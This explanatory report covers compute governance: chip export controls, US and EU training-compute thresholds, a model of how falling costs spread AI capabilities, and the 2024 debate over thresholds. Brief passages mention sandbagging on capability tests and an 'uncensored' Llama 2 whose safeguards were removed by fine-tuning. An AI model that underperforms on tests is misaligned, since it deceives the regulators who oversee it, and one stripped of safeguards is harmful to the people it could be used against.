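# How falling compute costs and the spread of AI capabilities changed the priorities of compute governance

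## Why computing power became something to govern, up to 2023

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power it needs. "Compute" means both that computing power and the chips that supply it. Governments practise compute governance when they forbid the sale of certain chips to a rival country, require companies to report very large AI projects, or pay for university researchers' time on a supercomputer. Tim Hwang was among the first to write about the idea, in 2018, and by October 2022 the United States had based a major trade restriction on it.

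Proponents of this approach pointed out a weakness early. Chips get cheaper and new training methods need fewer of them, so the price of building a model with given abilities keeps falling. A government can watch the few companies with the biggest computers and learn early about the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the moment and the companies that make them. But watching those companies does little about models as good as those of a few years ago, once hundreds of smaller groups can afford to build them. Researchers call the spread of a capability from its first developers to others diffusion, or proliferation when the capability is dangerous.

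### What a training run consumes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, a computer compares the network's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across a very large amount of text. Whoever has the finished weights can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

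The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition, a division or a check on which is larger. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained it this way in a June 2023 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. The transcript gives a figure of roughly 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If all eight billion people alive did one such operation every second without rest, they would need about 40 million years. FLOP is sometimes confused with FLOP per second, which has nearly the same abbreviation but measures a chip's speed rather than the total work in a training run.

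No ordinary computer can perform 10^25 operations in a useful time, so AI developers use chips descended from graphics processors, which engineers first built for video games and which perform the same simple operation many times in parallel. Heim thought that developers using general-purpose processors instead would need about a hundred times as many chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in AI training, and developers connect thousands of them into a cluster.

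Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses computing power separately from training. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies at once. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its workload. A rule about the size of training runs does not cover someone who has obtained a finished model and only runs it.

Developers kept enlarging their training runs because larger runs kept producing better models. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training task falls as compute, data and model size increase. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Better chips explain only a little of this growth. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys,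 doubled every two to two and a half years, so it grew less than a hundredfold over the same period. The rest came from companies spending far more money on far more chips. As a result, very few organisations could do the most advanced work. Heim estimated in 2023 that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a system of GPT-4's size.

### Why chips looked easier to control than data or algorithms

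Researchers usually list three technical ingredients of an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people matter too, though mostly by improving the other three. A regulator who controls one ingredient has some control over the model. The case for choosing compute was in print by August 2022, when Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) recommended it to competition lawyers as a "unit" of regulation, arguing that it makes both detection and remedies easier. The fullest statement of the case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which bases it on four properties of chips. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. A companion summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls suspicion about this healthy.

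Chips are excludable, in the economist's sense that an owner can keep other people from using them. Heim noted that an algorithm can be duplicated by copying and pasting, and that data is only a little harder to copy because there is so much of it. A chip has one location and a finite speed, so while one person uses it to the full, nobody else can. Its owner can cut off a customer by disconnecting the machine. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm.

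Chips are also easy to count. Their speed, memory and connection bandwidth are published, and analysts can total a mix of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has and for how long can use simple multiplication to find an upper limit on the size of model the company could have trained. Data and algorithms can't be measured this way, because 700 gigabytes of Wikipedia differ greatly from 700 gigabytes of internet forum posts, and a single new algorithmic idea can suddenly change the field.

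Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite a planned Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A building with that sort of power supply needs permits and shows up on satellite images. They also note that an operator might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images can't show which programs are running. For that, regulators depend on cloud companies, whose business rests on a promise not to look at what customers do. The companies do know how many chips each customer rented and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis.

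Finally, few firms can make these chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Heim thought excludability and countability were fundamental features of hardware, whereas the industry's concentration was a "state of affairs" that could change, though probably not soon.

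Heim said that compute governance would cover only large collections of specialised data-centre chips, starting at around 5,000 chips. He guessed that these specialised chips make up less than 1% of all chips. He was responding to a common worry that governing compute would mean governing every laptop and phone, and he half-jokingly agreed when Wiblin suggested renaming the subject "supercomputer governance". The case for compute governance holds only as long as dangerous models need a supercomputer.

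### Export controls, October 2022 and October 2023

The first major use of these ideas was against China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. It also restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can make them. The US needed its allies' cooperation, since the Dutch company ASML makes the crucial machines and much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. ASML needs lasers and software from American suppliers, which gave the US government a way to press its allies into similar rules. The US government cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, military uses of AI, and the use of computer vision against the Uyghurs as reasons for the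 controls.

BIS had to define an AI chip in terms that would hold up in law. The 2022 rule combined a chip's processing speed with its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, and set the bandwidth limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Heim explained that a limit on speed alone would have covered gaming hardware immediately and perhaps a MacBook five years later, whereas fast connections distinguish chips meant to work alongside thousands of others.

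Nvidia responded by selling a version for China with the same speed but a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that this reduced a Chinese developer's training efficiency by 10%, or at worst 30%, which he thought a determined buyer would accept. He wanted a penalty closer to tenfold. He also argued that an effective chip ban has a greater effect each year. If the best chips double in speed, a developer limited to the old ones needs twice as many to keep up, later four times and then sixteen, while the leaders are also enlarging their clusters. But this holds only if the rule caps speed, and the 2022 rule let Nvidia keep raising the speed of its Chinese versions without limit as long as their connections stayed slow.

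BIS tightened the rule on 17 October 2023. It replaced the bandwidth test with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections. An H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia could no longer avoid the rule by slowing its chips' connections, but the change introduced a problem the bandwidth test had been meant to avoid, because consumer chips keep getting faster and so approach any fixed speed threshold. Sastry and colleagues noted that these chips might one day serve the purposes the controls were meant to block.

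Opinion on the controls was mixed from the beginning. Heim was surer about the restrictions on manufacturing equipment than about those on chips, though on balance he favoured both. Some commentators thought the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before 2022. There were also doubts about enforcement, and Heim observed that chips become much harder to control once they have left the country. Diversion, in which legally sold chips are redirected to unlicensed buyers or places, later became a subject in its own right.

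### Thresholds in American and European law

The second tool, a training-compute threshold, applies domestically. It is a figure in FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under legal duties. Nobody can test an untrained model for dangerous abilities, but its training compute can be estimated in advance. A developer who books 5,000 chips for six months, for example, has given a fair idea of the scale of the model it plans to train. In the 2023 interview, Heim said such a threshold could trigger two kinds of permit: one for the company before training, similar to a driver's licence, and one for the finished model before release, once it had passed tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told the US Senate that licences above a compute threshold might be worth having.

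The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), dated 30 October 2023, was milder than a licensing requirement. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines.

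In 2023, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second meant about 100,000 H100s, five times the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip machine. At full utilization, which no real cluster reaches, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The general threshold was meant for future models, and no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues were writing, although one appeared to have passed the biological threshold.

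The European Union chose a lower threshold for a different purpose. Its AI Act, on which negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk and brings extra duties. The developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in that class. GPT-4's training run used about 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold was at the level of the frontier models of the time, while the American one was ten times higher.

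Neither threshold measures danger directly. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes better than human specialists, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so it would have fallen below even the biological threshold. Heim and colleagues use it to show that compute is a poor tool for regulating specialised models that need little compute to train and could do harm, because a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a lot of harmless work. They also expect any fixed threshold to go out of date and want regulators to review it periodically.

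### Early reasons to expect the tool to weaken

Half a year before the first chip rules, Kirchner (2022), in the forum post *Compute governance*, asked whether control of specialised chips might fail for technical reasons. Policy proposals at the time assumed that advanced AI needs these chips, which could be up to a thousand times as efficient as ordinary processors, an advantage equal to about twenty years of normal progress in chipmaking. Kirchner questioned how much of the chips' computation was wasted. Any one input activates only a small share of the units in a neural network, yet the standard method computes and updates all of them. Anshumali Shrivastava's research group had used a search technique called locality-sensitive hashing to guess which units would activate, and then computed only those. In one test, this let an ordinary 44-core processor train a network 3.5 times as fast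 as the V100, a specialised Nvidia chip, and a later version made with Intel raised the factor to seven.

If that held generally, export controls would be aimed at the wrong hardware. Ordinary processors have a large second-hand market, and existing scientific supercomputers are full of them. Kirchner didn't think it would hold, because the method works only where few units activate, nobody had shown it on very large systems, and the processors in the test were no cheaper than the specialised chip. Other researchers had also mostly ignored the method, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had spread through the field in about three years. His doubts were right at least up to 2023, when frontier training still ran on clusters of specialised chips. His more modest point about algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance,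 has lasted. Kirchner warned that policymakers who control hardware but ignore progress in software will misjudge what people can do with the chips they have.

Heim gave rough numbers for this in the 2023 interview. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, asked when one person with $100,000 could train a model as good as GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million by Altman's account. That would require a thousandfold fall in cost, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and hardware price-performance every two years. Together, these give one and a half doublings a year in compute efficiency, the performance that a dollar of training compute buys. At that rate, ten doublings take a little under seven years, and Heim said seven to eight.

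He expected the actual time to be longer. The yearly doubling came from studies of image recognition and might not carry over to language models. New ideas might get harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs, so outsiders in 2023 did not know how GPT-4 was built. Memory was another obstacle. The largest models took up half a terabyte to a terabyte, a single chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, and chip memory was growing more slowly than chip speed. Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could shorten the time. Alpaca, trained this way from a leaked Meta model, had recently achieved surprisingly good results at low cost.

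Wiblin found the obstacles less reassuring than Heim did, and the arithmetic supports his view. If they make the task four times harder, they delay it by two more doublings, or about sixteen months. He concluded that governments had a "five- or 10-year era" in which they could deny people the means to train such models. After that, they would have to choose between controlling hardware much more heavily and letting the models spread.

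Heim's reply drew on a paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe about what happens when AI needs less data, which he thought applied equally to compute. Rising efficiency has an access effect, because more people can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. It also has a performance effect, because the biggest spenders can get a better model for the same budget. Leaders therefore improve along with laggards, and even a small lead can matter a great deal. A self-driving car that is 98% reliable isn't good enough to use, and the first company to reach 100% may take the whole market. Heim added that compute at the frontier was doubling every six months, faster than efficiency was improving, so he thought the tool might last longer than Wiblin allowed, perhaps by decades.

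Heim thought defence had to come next. He expected only a few companies ever to be at the frontier, so governments could regulate them closely and make sure defenders got the strongest models first, to use against the weaker models everyone else would have by then. Monitoring of data centres would continue. Heim also wanted the police to be able to contact cloud providers directly, so that someone could switch off a system that was doing harm without months of legal delay.

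Wiblin imagined that this might lead to "sentinel" AIs that patrol the internet and fight hostile AIs too quickly for humans to follow. Heim answered that they were both speculating and that the defence might be more ordinary and manual. He was not optimistic that the police could hold off future AI systems with present technology, and he did not think the world was on track to prepare. He also conceded that the plan would go badly for attacks where the attacker starts with a large advantage, since a better model on the defending side may not be enough.

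## What falling costs do to leaders and followers, as modelled in 2023

Five months after the interview with Wiblin, Heim and two co-authors turned the access effect and the performance effect into a formal model of how cheaper training affects the leading AI developers and everyone else. The model appeared in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). They published a peer-reviewed version in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large academic conference on AI.

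The two effects come from the paper on data that Heim had mentioned to Wiblin, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe only partly agreed with the common expectation that companies with little data would catch up with data-rich rivals once algorithms could learn more from each example. They thought the large companies' systems would improve too, and that the same improvement might earn those companies more. Pilz and colleagues applied this reasoning to spending on compute instead of data, and they credit the 2020 paper with introducing many of their ideas.

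### From dollars to performance

In the model, a developer has i dollars to spend on training compute. The dollars buy b operations, and the number depends on hardware price-performance, which the authors write as a function f_h:

b = f_h(i)

The operations produce an AI model with performance p, which depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second leads straight from money to performance:

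p = f_a(f_h(i))

The combined function is compute efficiency. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving a coding problem, and it is harder to measure. Performance improves gradually as compute grows, while a capability may appear abruptly once performance is good enough. Pilz and colleagues also assume that the developer has enough training data.

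Both functions rise over time. Next year the same money will buy more operations, and the same operations will yield a better model. If f_h′ and f_a′ stand for next year's functions, then for any budget i:

f_a′(f_h′(i)) > f_a′(f_h(i)) > f_a(f_h(i))

The left-hand inequality holds because a dollar buys more operations next year, provided that more compute always gives a better model. Tucker and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption about data. The right-hand inequality holds because next year's algorithms are better. So a developer who spends the same amount next year gets a better model, which is the performance effect.

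The access effect follows from the same inequality. A given budget will buy more performance next year than it does this year, so if performance varies smoothly with spending, some smaller budget will then buy exactly this year's performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the curve moves up, and because it slopes upwards, it also moves to the left.

### Three developers and Capability X

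Pilz and colleagues then imagine three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors spend significant sums without trying to lead, such as a big company adding AI tools to its products or a small AI company on a limited budget. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. They also suppose that some ability, called Capability X, appears in any model whose performance passes a certain level.

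At the start, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, and it trains the first one. The secondary actor and the individual also have better models than before, but not good enough to have X. The secondary actor reaches X after the next round and the individual after the one following, by which time the large investor has moved well past it. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's summary of the paper, adds a still more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has when the secondary actor reaches X, so a government in this scenario faces a new problem at the frontier just as the old one starts to spread.

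### What the model implies in dollars and years

The paper's diagrams are conceptual and carry no dollar figures, but the rates it cites are enough for an example. It reports that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. These gains multiply, as Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI, had pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). After one year, a dollar buys 2^(1/2), or 1.41, times as many operations, and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/9), or 2.52. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

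Suppose a leader spends $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost, on a model with Capability X. Matching that model costs about $28 million after one year, $7.9 million after two and $2.2 million after three. A secondary actor with $5 million needs the cost to fall 20-fold, which takes about 2.4 years. One with $100,000 needs a 1,000-fold fall, which takes about 5.4 years. Heim's estimate in the interview was longer, at seven to eight years for the same fall, mainly because he assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled only once a year.

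All of this is arithmetic on assumptions, and the nine-month figure is the shakiest input. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated it from models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had measured a halving every 16 months on the same collection by asking how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a famous network of 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that this way of measuring could give answers about ten times apart, depending on how hard a target the researcher picks. With chips still doubling in price-performance every two years, the different algorithmic rates give these waiting times for a $100 million model:

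| Compute needed halves every | Cost falls each year by a factor of | Wait for a $5 million developer | Wait for a $100,000 developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11.3 | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 9 months | 3.6 | 2.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 16 months | 2.4 | 3.5 years | 8.0 years |
| 25 months | 2.0 | 4.4 years | 10.2 years |

Actual prices give some support to the middle of the range. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

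*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected a similar figure for language models. It assumed that chips double in price-performance every 2.1 years and that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. It put the cost of the final training run alone, for a model of GPT-4's performance, at $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CNAS also multiplied two past trends and extended them, and it warned of "tremendous uncertainty". The hardware trend at least has not slowed since. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found a doubling every 1.7 years for chips bought between 2023 and 2025. These numbers seem to suggest a lag of two to four years for a well-funded company, and are consistent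 with anything from three to ten years for an individual.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Pilz and colleagues list three simplifying assumptions in their account: each developer's budget stays constant, everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, and nobody can use a model they did not train. None of these is true, and the paper describes what changes when each one is dropped.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016, at cloud rental prices. This growth in leaders' spending does not delay followers, because the price of matching an old model depends on chips and algorithms, not on what the leader does next. But it leaves them further behind. When the $5 million developer reaches Capability X after 2.4 years, a leader with a constant budget is spending 20 times as much. A leader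 whose budget grew 2.5-fold a year is spending about $870 million, more than 170 times the follower's budget.

Newer models also take longer to spread if only the leader's budget grows. The model this leader trains after three years costs about $1.6 billion, and the developer with a $5 million budget needs four and a half years to match it. While the leader's budget keeps growing, governments therefore have more warning before each new capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues doubted that this growth could last long. Followers can also raise their budgets, which lets them catch up sooner.

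Efficiency improvements do not reach everyone at once either. When companies keep their methods secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the methods spread only through leaks, staff who change employer, or independent discovery. Google, Amazon and Meta also design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers would. In the extreme case, a follower gets cheaper chips but no new algorithms, so its costs halve only every two years, and the $5 million developer waits 8.6 years. Real followers do better because, as CNAS noted, some information leaks out and open-source developers can improve algorithms by working on smaller models. Pilz and colleagues add, in a footnote, that leaders might one day use their own AI models to speed up research on chips and algorithms, which would widen the gap again.

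The paper's equations leave out the possibility that some algorithmic advances help only developers who already have a lot of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a test of a miniature transformer for images, which had only as much compute as a network from 1989. It did badly, although larger transformers are among the best image models. An advance like this gives leaders better models but does nothing for someone with $100,000, so the inequality from which both effects follow is false for small budgets.

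Export controls deliberately create the reverse situation, in which a developer can use new algorithms but not new chips. CNAS modelled this case, assuming perfect enforcement and a developer with no chips better than those of 2020. By 2027 that developer would pay about ten times as much as an unrestricted rival to train a frontier model, and it would soon be unable to afford to compete. Yet better algorithms alone would cut the cost of matching GPT-4 from $50 million in 2022 to $7 million in 2024. CNAS concluded that restricted developers would reach frontier capabilities only two to three years after the leaders, and that restrictions on compute would "slow, but not halt" the spread. This conclusion depends on algorithms circulating freely, but the leading companies were already restricting access to theirs, and a developer with neither new chips nor new algorithms could not advance.

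Leaders also lose ground where better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds little. At such a ceiling, falling costs barely improve the leaders' results, but they let smaller developers reach the same performance for less money and catch up. Tucker and colleagues had warned against assuming that ceilings are as low as they look, since a small gain in accuracy can make a system much more reliable. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first mistake, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999.

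Even if performance does reach a ceiling, a leader may keep its customers for other reasons. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival. Where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or litigation, a small advantage may be enough to win.

The least realistic assumption is that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Anyone can use GPT-4 through OpenAI's website or API, where OpenAI can watch for misuse and cut people off. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights in July 2023, and nobody can take them back. CNAS reports that 19 hours of further training was enough to produce an "uncensored" version without the model's safeguards. Pilz and colleagues worried that rival companies,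 states or major terrorist groups might steal weights that developers had kept private.

If a developer publishes its model's weights, the person with $100,000 no longer has to wait 5.4 years for training to become affordable. That person gets Capability X after 2.4 years if one of the $5 million developers publishes, and immediately if the leader does. CNAS argues that the cheaper a model becomes to train, the more likely it is that someone who can afford it will also want to release it. It counted 14 months between GPT-3 and an open-source equivalent, and seven months between GPT-3.5 and its equivalent. Both intervals are much shorter than the 2.4 years in the example, so the simple form of the model overestimates how much time there is.

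### Oversight for the frontier, preparation for the spread

Pilz and colleagues conclude from this that governments have two tasks, which need different tools. The first is to oversee large compute investors closely, because the most dangerous capabilities probably need high performance and so appear among these investors first. The second is to prepare for many others to gain the same capabilities, because overseeing the leaders will not prevent that.

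Compute is a good tool for the first part because a government can find the right companies by looking for the largest clusters. It can then require those companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Large clusters can also run many copies of a model, so control over them lets a government intervene when a model already in use does harm.

Pilz and colleagues qualify all this with the words "at least for a time". If the compute needed halves every nine months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 after two and a half years and 10^24 after five. A regulator who watches only the largest clusters will then no longer see who is acquiring it. The regulator could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but would then have to watch more developers every year, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

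Heim and Pilz call the interval between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to less careful groups the "critical period", and they expect it to be short. Leaders know the most about a new capability during this period, so Heim and Pilz want governments to make them share what they know early enough for others to build defences or restrict the materials an attacker would need. Publishing a model's weights ends the critical period at once, so they recommend that developers give access to approved researchers instead. This reduces openness. Heim and Pilz acknowledge that publication lets independent researchers scrutinise a model, and they count on controlled access to preserve most of that benefit.

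The second part also relies on the defence that Heim had described to Wiblin, in which stronger models protect against weaker ones. This works best in software security, where an advanced model could find and fix a program's flaws before a weaker one exploits them. Leaders can also run more copies, which helps even where performance has reached a ceiling. But the advantage is greatest against individuals and much smaller against an authoritarian state that trains near-frontier models. Defences may also need powers that people are reluctant to grant, such as permission to act on sensitive networks without human approval, or to read private messages in search of manipulation.

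Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology is one of the fields where, as Heim had conceded in the interview, a better model may not be enough. Even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. Three years earlier, Tucker and colleagues had similarly thought that wider access would increase the chance of misuse, and that the net effect would depend on whether attack or defence improves faster in a given field.

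Pilz and colleagues say that where defence will not work, governments may have to limit the spread of AI capabilities, for instance by controlling access to compute much more tightly or by declaring moratoria on certain kinds of research. The researchers would like these mechanisms to exist before anyone needs them. Governments may also have to limit the spread if a future model turns out to be uncontrollable, since a defender could hardly rely on such a model. Leading companies could agree to pause, but a pause works only while few groups are able to continue, and the access effect increases the number of such groups every year. Pilz and colleagues admit that full control over the spread "may remain an elusive goal" even with global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

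The two parts overlap somewhat, because tight control of compute returns in the second as a way to gain time, when the amount of compute needed is already falling. It can work for a while against a capability that still needs a large cluster. The worked example suggests that it would hold back a well-funded follower for a few years at best.

### Small biology models and late discoveries

The claim that dangerous capabilities appear first among the biggest spenders is weakest in biology, where specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 need little compute. Pilz and colleagues concede in a footnote that models which predict how a virus interacts with its host might help someone make a biological weapon. For comparison, they cite the original AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 operations to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A university group could afford that, so a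 large investor would not necessarily develop such a model first.

It is also unclear whether compute is the right thing to measure for biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the same research centre as Heim, accepts that compute strongly predicts what chatbots can do, but treats its link to the abilities of biological tools as an open question. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised biology models. A compute rule might catch some of these protein language models, but would probably miss most of the specialised models.

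There may be no interval before capabilities spread in biology either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers who made the count examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Anyone could download those tools as soon as their makers published them, so there was no period when only a few careful developers had them.

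"Potentially dangerous" is a broad label, and an attacker with such a tool still needs a laboratory and materials, which is why Pilz and colleagues want synthetic DNA orders screened. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, and they may well be right. But the exception is in the field where they think defence is hardest, so the gap is more serious than a footnote suggests.

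The other weak point is that a developer may not know what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues accept that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities will be discovered only after a model is in wide use, perhaps by people who misuse it. Governments can start preparing only after the discovery, but costs start falling when the leader trains the model, or earlier. If nobody notices Capability X in the example for a year, 1.4 of the 2.4 years remain before the $5 million developer has it too. If the compute needed halves every four months, less than three months remain. If the leader published the weights during that year, the capability spread before anyone knew about it.

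## The 2024 dispute over training-compute thresholds

A government that wants to oversee the biggest spenders needs a legal rule to identify them. By the end of 2023 the United States and the European Union had both chosen training-compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in the US executive order and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. During 2024 researchers argued over whether compute was the right thing to measure and how long any fixed threshold could stay useful as algorithms and chips improved.

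### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the fullest defence of the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, posted in May and revised in August. They argue that more training compute usually brings greater capabilities, which usually mean more risk because people can do more harm with the model and more people come to rely on it. They concede at the start that neither link is exact, since a few abilities get worse with scale and the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes. They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

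Heim and Koessler still defend training compute as a practical measure for thresholds. They argue that a developer can estimate it before training and a cloud company can check the estimate against its own records. They add that a developer can't use less compute without making the model worse, unless it also finds better algorithms. Training compute also tracks cost. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, they put a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million, so a threshold in that range spares most startups and academics.

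Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but they are harder to base a law on. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent, and a company could make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms and so would not go out of date in the same way. They advised regulators against using it because researchers have not agreed how to measure it and developers might have to reveal their methods.

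Heim and Koessler proposed using compute only to identify which models need closer scrutiny. A developer whose model is above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would decide which further safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, could start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the risk in depth. Heim and Koessler thought that the US executive order and the EU AI Act mostly worked this way already, since the order required only reports and the Act lets a developer contest its model's classification.

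Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare compute thresholds with two other kinds. Compute is the furthest from actual harm but the easiest to measure, so it serves as an initial filter. Capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, are closer to harm and can trigger extra safety measures. Risk thresholds directly limit how likely a given harm may be. American aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

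### Hooker's objections

The best-known criticism is Sara Hooker's July 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which sells language models. She concluded that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She first argues that the link between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Developers who remove duplicates and poor-quality text from their training data can get the same performance from a smaller dataset, and so from fewer operations. Training a model to follow instructions, letting it use tools such as a search engine, and letting it read longer inputs also improve it a great deal while adding little or nothing to the training total. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best scores among models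 with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

She next argues that nobody can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but regulators need to know when it will be able to do something dangerous. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute, but others have improved erratically. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and small errors grow when someone extends the curve by several orders of magnitude. No government that adopted a threshold had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Hooker accepts that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear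 in models far below either threshold.

It was also unclear which operations to count. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to only some of its parts, and neither law specified whether to count the operations spent on all the parts or only on the active ones. Hooker favored counting them all. Nor was it clear whether to add together the training operations of separate models when a product averages their outputs or passes a question through a chain of them. Developers often continue training a model that somebody else released, so no single company knows the total. The total also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training.

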